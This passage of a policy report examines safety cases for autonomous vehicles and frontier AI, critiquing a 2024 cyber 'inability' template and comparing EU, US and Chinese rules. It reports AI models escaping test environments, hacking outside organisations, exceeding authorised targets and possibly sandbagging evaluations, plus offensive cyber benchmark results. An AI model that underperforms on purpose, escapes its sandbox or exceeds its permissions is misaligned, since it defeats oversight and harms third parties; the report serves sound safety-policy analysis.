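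At the same meeting, Japan raised the larger issue of "end-to-end" systems, which some developers now use. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. It is difficult to see why such a model made a decision, or to reproduce a failure after a crash. A safety case with one argument for perception and another for decision-making might not suit such a system. Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

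The EU's rules set criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. The templates mentioned in the text on EUR-Lex are for the certificate that the authority issues.

American law leaves less room for a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which Sidley notes must be specific and objective. In July 2026 the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month it also gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a driverless car and promised that the rules would evolve with the company's technology, Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports.

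NHTSA is taking comments on its voluntary guidance until at least July 2027. Congress could go further by passing the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require a safety case for automated trucks in interstate commerce. UL Standards & Engagement recommends UL 4600 as a way to meet that requirement, though it publishes the standard and would benefit if manufacturers used it.

### What became of ISO 26262

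Developers kept using ISO 26262 even though it was no longer enough for driverless cars. A driverless car still has motors, brakes and wiring that can fail, and the old standard suits those parts. UL 4600 is designed to work with ISO 26262. According to the contributor's guide, most teams are expected to use either ISO 26262 or an American military standard underneath UL 4600.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the standards now fit together. In addition to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, other standards cover assumptions about road users and tests based on traffic scenarios, and UL 4600 covers the overall safety case. The paper also tries to update the concept of controllability by adding transferability and predictability.

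Adding new standards around the old one let the industry keep what worked, but it also created gaps between the standards that someone has to check. In a driverless electric car, the team working under ISO 26262 might assume that the driving software will brake if the motor surges, while the driving software team might assume that the motor always responds correctly to commands. Both teams could finish their documents without anyone testing what the car does when the motor surges near a pedestrian.

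## Are AI safety arguments settled enough to standardise? The cyber template tested

ISO 26262 was nine years old when UL 4600 appeared, but a 2024 template for frontier AI has dated much faster. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that its model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the government body now called the AI Security Institute.

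No regulator requires this template. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes it as a proof of concept for part of a safety case. A full safety case would also have to cover matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training. But the template is detailed enough that other researchers have found specific faults in it.

### How the template works

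The main claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this claim by type of attack. For conventional attacks, the developer argues that the model would not make attackers more capable even if it had no safeguards. Novel attacks need a separate argument.

The argument about conventional attacks has four steps:

1. The developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the energy supply. This attacker might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend.
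2. It chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. One set of exercises tests whether it can discover weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them.
3. It decides how to run the tests. It might let the model work alone, have an expert give it hints, or compare people who can use the model with people who can't.
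4. It compares the results with human scores. The model passes if it does not score higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice", such as someone with one to three years' professional experience.

Suppose non-experts solve 10 of 50 tasks without help, apprentices solve 25, and the model solves 18. The developer could then claim that the model would not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. It would also need evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the apprentices were typical, and that the testers got the model's best performance, for instance by giving the model software tools and training it further on similar tasks. If better tools raised the model's score to 30, the argument would fail.

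| Part | What the template supplies | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The wording | The meaning of "unacceptable", and how it will release the model |
| Risk models | Types of attacker and a few examples | Its own list, with reasons for thinking the list is adequate |
| Proxy tasks | Two kinds of exercise | The tasks, the pass marks, and evidence that both are suitable |
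| Tests | Three ways to run them | Its choice, and a record of how hard the testers tried |
| Results | The comparison to make | The scores and an independent review |

Goemans and colleagues also list eight "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. One is that testers may choose tasks the model does badly on because their company wants to release it. A template that lists weaknesses in its argument is more useful to reviewers than one that lists only claims, although the developer still has to deal with each weakness.

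### Assumptions the template takes for granted

Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for three assumptions. One is that the proxy tasks are adequate as long as the tasks and their pass marks are suitable. Another is that the only two main causes of a misleadingly low score are testers not trying hard enough and the model deliberately underperforming.

The remaining assumption is that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is considered logically true because the two are opposites. But as defined, conventional attacks use techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while novel attacks use speculative AI abilities and currently unknown methods. An attack using a technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used before fits neither definition.

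The pass mark has a similar problem. The developer claims that the model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level, but the model fails only if it scores higher than an apprentice. A model that solved exactly 25 tasks in the example would pass, even though it did as well as the apprentices. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but if a regulator had made the template binding, every developer would have copied them until the regulator corrected it.

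The advice to concentrate on the "easiest" risk models is a more serious problem. Goemans and colleagues reason that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is more plausible for people, who usually learn easy skills first, than for AI. A model may be bad at something a beginner can do and still save an expert weeks of tedious work.

The template also counts a model as adding to the risk only if it lets an attacker perform at a higher skill level, not if it lets the same attacker target a hundred companies instead of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend research on the volume of attacks. By November 2026, volume had become a practical problem. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found AI was making attacks faster,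 cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. A developer could therefore have completed the template honestly and missed much of this harm.

### The claim about novel attacks

Testers can't easily write a task for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask the developer to show that it monitors for novel attacks, will revise its safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline in an emergency. They use this evidence to support the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

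Feakins and colleagues object that evidence supports this claim directly, with no argument in between. The template's description of each element confirms this, since it places the three pieces of evidence immediately under the claim. Some claim does have to rest directly on evidence, and CAE, the notation that Goemans and colleagues use, lets writers skip an obvious step. But this step is no more obvious than concluding that a building poses no risk of fire because it has a fire alarm and an evacuation plan.

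The missing argument would have to be that the developer will notice a new kind of attack and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This claim is weaker than "no risk" and doesn't depend on the model being incapable of serious harm. The argument can't work for a model that anyone can download because, as Goemans and colleagues note, the developer has no effective way to take it offline.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) had already sketched an argument to fill this gap. In its example, the developer detects any new kind of attack within one day, revises the safety case within another five days, and takes the model offline within one more day. No past attack of a new kind caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one should not either.

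These details were made up to try out a method, and the argument is not presented as a strong one. Writing it down makes its problems easy to see. Five of the seven days are spent revising a document while the model is apparently still online. The historical comparison starts when someone detects the attack, so it leaves out earlier damage. It also assumes that AI-enabled attacks will be no more destructive than earlier ones, which is a large part of what the developer is supposed to show.

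### Can anyone say how convincing the argument is?

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, to assess how confident a decision-maker should be in the template's main claim. The writers first build an argument in which each step follows logically from the one below. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and someone decides whether any remaining doubts are acceptable. No one tries to calculate a probability until these steps are done.

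For the calculation, they took the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They gave each part of the claim two illustrative probabilities, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for a supporting assumption, for example, that a test of the emergency plan was realistic.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption | Combined |
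|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day. | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false. | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| These activities follow one another without delay. | | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If the probabilities are independent, the overall confidence is their product:

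0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17

A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. These are 0.4 and 0.2 for the first row, 0.1 and 0.1 for the second, 0.2 and 0.3 for the third, and 0.2 for the last, which makes 1.5. Because the total is more than 1, the minimum confidence this method guarantees is zero.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated that the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven numbers to be 95% confident in the claim, because 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. These seven numbers are only a small part of the template. In an argument with 50 such numbers, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 70% confidence overall.

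It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. Each extra uncertain step also lowers the overall score, so a developer that spells out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unsaid. A regulator that set a minimum score would therefore reward the omissions that safety cases are supposed to expose. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are mainly useful for comparing versions of an argument. They also cite a study based on interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and only one positively.

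The comparisons did help to identify the weakest steps. Detection was the weakest, because ordinary attacks of a new kind have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks. Overcoming that objection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. The next concern was pressure on managers to keep the model online, and overcoming it would raise confidence from 17% to 20%. The paper suggests, as one remedy, that an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions, and a regulator could act on this without believing any of the percentages.

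Detection also creates a problem that more work may not solve. If a developer doubts its monitoring, the method requires it to assess the risk from attacks the monitoring misses. But the developer set up the monitoring because it couldn't predict those attacks, so it has little to base the assessment on.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold. They had no human experts available, so they gave 50 copies of a small OpenAI model various expert roles and let them revise their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this method produced better-calibrated probabilities than the site's users. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

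For seven of the eight defeaters, the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The exception, at 19%, was that a model would scheme to defeat the extra training testers use to bring out its abilities. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. The narrow range may also mean the method could hardly distinguish between the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to deal with most of the defeaters, so the estimates describe an unfinished template.

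Their exercise still improved the argument, mostly because they had to write down what each step depended on. They suggest that developers and regulators may more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding than for a trusted number. A common template could help, since both sides would at least be discussing the same steps.

### How models outgrew the argument

The template suited the models available in 2024. The AI Security Institute thought it offered a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but warned that confidence in it should fall as test scores approached the pass marks.

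Scores reached that point quickly. In April 2026 the institute reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, the type of exercise Goemans and colleagues had proposed. Apprentices are two levels below experts on their scale. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that typically takes human professionals about 20 hours.

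GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was a further advance. OpenAI itself announced that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
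|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy had stronger security than the network Claude Mythos Preview had attacked and, unlike that network, had no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

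Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The non-expert in the template has $1,000, enough for about 20 such runs. The article also notes that no security team was defending the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards.

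The first two caveats are good reasons not to assume that the model could break into a well-defended power company. But an inability argument requires switching off the safeguards, because the developer has to show that the model would be harmless without them. A high score means that the developer needs a different argument, though it doesn't prove that the public version is dangerous.

OpenAI's published safety evidence for GPT-6 Astra is largely about safeguards. OpenAI says it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and tests how well it resists jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

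Some of the evidence concerns the model's own behaviour. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

None of this fits the blanks in the 2024 template. The refusal rate, for instance, raises questions that don't come up in an inability argument. If 8.5% of requests get through, can an attacker simply keep trying? How soon does the monitoring identify the account, and can the attacker open another? The institute's separate template for misuse safeguards would suit these questions better.

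### What a binding template would have done

If a regulator had made the 2024 template compulsory, OpenAI could not honestly have completed it for GPT-6 Astra, and the regulator would have had to block the release or make an exception. A block, which some people would welcome, would have stopped the model because it no longer fitted the template, without the regulator having considered whether the safeguards were good enough.

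Under a "comply or explain" rule, OpenAI could have submitted an argument about safeguards instead. Reviewers would then have had no common form for the most capable model, where they probably needed the most help. The template would still have helped with weaker models, but their arguments are easier to judge.

A less scrupulous developer might have filled in the same template with harder tasks. Neither model in Irregular's comparison solved an Elite challenge, so a developer could truthfully report that its model had failed the hardest tasks. A careful reader of the template would object, because the developer is supposed to test the easiest dangerous abilities. But the report would satisfy a reviewer who only checked for a list of tasks, a pass mark and a score below it.

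Named tests can become outdated even faster than the argument. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes assessed a model called Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, so the test could no longer show whether a later model was better.

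Regulators would struggle to keep up. The FDA took more than four and a half years to finalise its draft guidance on infusion pumps. At that speed, an AI regulator that started in late 2024 would publish its final cyber template in 2029.

Parts of the template still apply. The institute expects arguments about safeguards to include some claims about inability, such as that the model can't cause harm intentionally. Testers also still have to show that they brought out the model's full ability, because they can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevent unless they know what the model could do without them. A regulator could reuse those parts in a new template, but it would have to replace the claim they originally supported.

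### What the institute says it doesn't know

The institute's staff do not claim to have settled the form of these arguments. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They list open problems, including how to word the top claim, which notation works best, how to quantify confidence and how far arguments and tests generalise.

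The wording of the top claim matters most for a regulator. Goemans and colleagues wrote "unacceptable cyber risk" without giving a number, because they thought a precise threshold would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver. They left others to decide what is acceptable, taking AI's benefits into account. That is reasonable in a research paper, but if a regulator did the same, every developer would set its own limit. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining unacceptable risk as more than a specified chance of causing a specified number of deaths or amount of financial loss. The regulator would still have to choose the numbers, and developers would have to find evidence precise enough to meet them.

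Notation is easier to standardise. Goemans and colleagues use CAE, while Feakins and colleagues use GSN. A regulator could allow both, or choose one despite some complaints. Neither choice would settle whether monitoring is enough to deal with novel attacks.

It is much less clear how far the argument generalises, though the institute thinks the approach should work well for other dangers. Capture-the-flag exercises are unusually convenient because a computer can check at once whether the model found the hidden text. Biological weapons have no equivalent test, since nobody can let a model help make one to see whether it works. Testers have to rely more on indirect tasks, so they need a longer argument to connect the test results to the real danger.

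Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also ask whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024 and treated it as hypothetical. It is a particular problem for an inability argument, which depends on low scores. If a model recognises that it is being tested and has some reason to hold back, a low score may reflect its choice rather than its ability. A high score is easier to trust, because a model can't complete an attack by pretending to have the skill.

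Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model further on successful examples, which should make it harder for the model to hide an ability. They accept that this can fail, for example if the examples are poor or the training doesn't carry over to new tasks. A regulator would therefore struggle to set an acceptance criterion for this training.

More realistic tests might also help, since a model would have less reason to treat them differently from ordinary use. The template already calls for realistic conditions, which can include internet access. But in August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute had given them access to match the tools an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).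 It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. A developer that followed the template closely could face the same problem, because the most realistic test might be too dangerous to run.

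## What AI laws and company frameworks already standardise

No major AI law includes a template like the 2024 cyber one. Most legislators have listed the subjects developers must cover and left the reasoning to the developers. The EU also issues fill-in forms for some factual matters, and China sets pass marks for tests. The table places each scheme on the six-degree scale used earlier for the infusion pump.

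| Scheme | What it fixes | Nearest degree | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Headings, four risks to cover, and some kinds of evidence | Contents list plus list of hazards | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |
| EU model documentation form | Questions, and some of the permitted answers | Fixed form | Optional |
| EU training-data summary | Questions | Fixed form | Compulsory |
| EU rights impact questionnaire | Nothing yet | Probably a fixed form | Still in development in mid-2026 |
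| US state laws | Subjects | Contents list | California's is in force, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |
| China's filing rules | Size of each test, and its pass mark | Acceptance criteria without an argument | Compulsory for many public services |

### What goes into an EU model report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

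Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety and security commitments. Before a model goes on the EU market, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report covers:

- how the model works, how people are expected to use it, and how the developer wants it to behave
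- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, how the testers brought out the model's full ability, and human scores where these exist
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the estimated risks, comparing the model with and without its safeguards
- the safeguards, their limitations, and the protection against theft of the model
- reports from independent evaluators, or a reason for not having any

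The developer must also give a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable. This part is close to a safety case, and the developer builds it in four steps:

1. In its safety framework, the developer defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached.
2. It explains why using these tiers will keep the risk acceptable.
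3. It compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in ability and safeguards that attackers get round.
4. In the Model Report, it justifies its conclusion, lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how it decided to go ahead.

Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where novices using its model complete 50% of a laboratory proxy task. It leaves a margin of ten percentage points, so it treats 40% as the limit. Novices complete 30%, and the developer argues that the risk is acceptable unless someone connects the model to specialist biology software. The developer has followed all four steps, but the Code does not establish whether 50% was a sensible tier or whether ten points is enough margin.

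The list of conditions is probably the most useful part for a reviewer. If one of them comes true, the developer must update the report. With a few exceptions, it must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. Feakins and colleagues wanted an argument that changes with the system, and the list requires the developer to say in advance what would change it.

The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They must use tiers for the four named risks, but can choose another kind of criterion for the rest if tiers don't suit.

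For security, the Code has something like a "comply or explain" rule. A developer can replace the listed protections with others that achieve the same objective if it justifies them in the report.

### Where the EU comes closest to a template

One kind of argument in the Code does have its reasoning laid out in advance. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if three conditions hold:

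- It can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip some other duties, such as publishing a summary of the report. The developer supplies the models, the scores and its reasons, so this is a small template with an acceptance criterion. It works because the claim is only comparative, much like the one FDA accepts for infusion pumps.

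To limit drift between versions, the Code requires a reference model that either was on the market before the Code or has been through a full assessment. The first option is lenient, because being on the market in early 2025 doesn't show that a model was safe. But the developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must include the justification but can omit the full test results. The regulator could therefore spend up to three weeks with the argument for a model already on the market but without most of the evidence.

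The EU has gone into more detail about who is responsible for risk. A company can satisfy that part of the GPAI Code of Practice by following a model arrangement in which a board committee oversees risk, executives own it, someone outside research and product development monitors it, and internal auditors are in place. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Responsibility was easier to standardise because most large companies already have boards and auditors, while there is no agreed way to show that a frontier model is safe.

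Others have supplied some of what the regulator left out. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety and security framework to fit the Code and put it in the public domain as an editable document. A new developer could get most of a framework by changing the company name.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

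The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office asked about issues such as security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

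Security and external evaluation are both standard subjects in a Model Report, but the Office still had to ask about them. This suggests that common headings don't save a regulator from asking its own questions, though they may help it see what to ask. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

The developer publishes only a summary of its report, with sensitive material removed, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could compare the justifications in two full reports, but outside researchers would usually have to compare what the companies chose to release.

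### The EU's fill-in forms

The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) also includes a fill-in Model Documentation Form. A developer ticks boxes for the kinds of data its model handles and picks a size band, from under 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to over a trillion. It also writes short descriptions, with a recommended 20 words for the architecture, 200 for why it made its main training choices, and 400 for the training process.

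Signatories must record all this information but don't have to use the form. The form works well for this because its questions are mostly about what the model is and how the developer built it. Two hundred words would leave very little room to argue that the model is safe.

The second form, for a public summary of training data, is compulsory. The European Commission published it on 24 July 2025 to provide "a common minimal baseline" of information, according to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), developers must complete the form before they put a model on the EU market. They have until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duty began in August 2025. The form has three sections, on the model, the sources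 of its data, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

The AI Act also provides for a third form, a questionnaire for organisations that must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights. The AI Office was still developing it in mid-2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide from the compliance vendor Aona. The EU has postponed the duty to carry out these assessments to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, already includes its own questionnaire.

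### How companies filled in the training-data form

The training-data form is a compulsory template that a regulator wrote for AI developers, though it is not a safety case. Researchers have checked what developers did with it.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for completed forms in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout, and none from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They scored each on 242 questions about whether the information was clear, complete and usable. The form from the Swiss project Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 93%, while Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33%. When asked whether it had used certain data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

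Even with a common form, the documents varied so much that Blankvoort and colleagues found them laborious to compare. They thought tighter limits on the format of each answer would have helped. They also struggled to work out what an ideal answer would be, because they didn't know why the Commission had chosen some fields and left out others. Wassyng and colleagues had made the same complaint about medical device standards, whose clauses seldom come with reasons.

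Once enforcement began, many more companies filled in the form, but the answers were still poor. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that Blankvoort and Pandit belong to, gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The form has a field for the web domains the developer crawled, but no developer named specific sites. Many listed Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so readers could not tell whether it had. The Lab accused most companies of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty.

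By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker and graded 64 of them. It had also listed another 46 models that it thought should have a summary. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got D+ for usefulness, while Apertus and several other small or open projects got A+.

These grades depend on the Lab's own view of what the law requires. Its scoring method also treats optional questions as compulsory, which penalises a company that answered only what it had to. Some high scorers also had easier forms to fill in. Bria, which makes image models, had little to disclose because it uses only licensed data. A company facing copyright lawsuits has good reasons to be vague, however the form is designed.

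But that is also a warning about safety templates. Companies avoided naming websites even when a template had a field for it, and justifying a claim about catastrophic risk is much harder. The developers with the most awkward facts about a model's risks would have the strongest reasons to give vague answers such as "may use".

The form made some comparisons possible. Maynard, who compiled completed forms into a dataset, argues that any value they have comes from putting them side by side. For example, readers can see that Apertus used only public datasets and Bria only licensed ones. Comparing the largest companies is less informative. Maynard found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI all answered "yes" to all six types of data source, so readers learn almost nothing from those answers about how the companies' data differs. Google answered only three of the six questions.

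### American laws and the documents they accept

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists what the framework must describe, including how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses where to set these thresholds and may use several tiers. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

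The law lists what a framework must contain but provides no official form. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a company publishes nothing or breaks its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework before the company releases a model. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which they are less likely to break than precise ones. A template could reduce that incentive by requiring every company to be precise about the same things.

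When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Later amendments addressed this by bringing it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the final version, according to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

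According to the law firm Wiley, a developer can include its transparency report information in a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model, and can redact sensitive details if it justifies and records the redactions. Accepting existing documents saves work but loses much of the benefit of a common form, because each company can keep its own order, headings and level of detail.

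The Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can make rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and might use that power to specify a format for the reports. It would be sensible to look first at how companies completed the EU's training-data form.

Illinois's SB 315 takes another approach to quality by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a weak framework could pass every year, and the audits would resemble those Haddon-Cave criticised for looking at process and ignoring substance. Judging whether a framework is adequate would require agreed criteria, and somebody would probably write a common list.

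### China's pass marks

China's rules are more prescriptive. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has to file it with the authorities and submit a safety assessment. A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version covers 31 risks, from political content that the state forbids to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its main numbers are:

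| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check a random sample of the training data. | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| People check the model's answers to test questions. | 1,000 answers | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model gets questions it should refuse. | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95%. |
| The model gets questions it should answer. | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5%. |

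These are acceptance criteria with almost no argument attached. Filings are easy to compare, and a company knows exactly what it has to achieve. The last two tests work well together because a company can't pass both by making its model refuse everything.

But a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whether those answers are mildly offensive jokes or useful instructions for an attack. The company also compiles its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and can do the assessment itself, so it has an incentive to write questions its model handles well. Officials can test a model too, but the percentage in the filing means little unless they know how hard the questions were. In a safety case, the company would have to explain why these questions represent what users will ask and why 90% is good enough.

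### Comparing companies on biological weapons

Most of the American and European rules leave the thresholds to the developer, and developers' policies differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine include capability thresholds, nine specify when the company would halt a release, and only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full capability in tests.

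The policies also cover different dangers. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation, although the EU Code makes it one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, so the Code's common list requires them to assess a risk that their own policies did not track.

Biological weapons are a better test of comparability because nearly every company covers them. For each of three companies, the table shows the lower of the thresholds that METR quotes. Anthropic has since issued version 3 of its policy, so its row describes the earlier version.

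| | Who gets help | What the model enables | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

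The three thresholds can require different judgements about the same evidence. Suppose a company runs a trial in which science graduates try a laboratory proxy task, and 20% succeed with a search engine and 30% with the model. Under Anthropic's threshold, the company must decide whether this help is "significant" and whether the graduates could also deploy a weapon. Under OpenAI's, it must decide whether the help is "meaningful", but it can ignore deployment.

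Google DeepMind's threshold requires a further estimate, of how much harm would follow. Assume, very crudely, that the trial reflects success in real attacks. If one group makes a serious attempt every ten years and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the extra expected harm is:

0.1 attempts a year × 0.10 extra chance of success × 10,000 deaths = 100 deaths a year

If there is only one attempt every hundred years, the answer falls to 10. The laboratory result is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from a guess about how many people want to commit mass murder.

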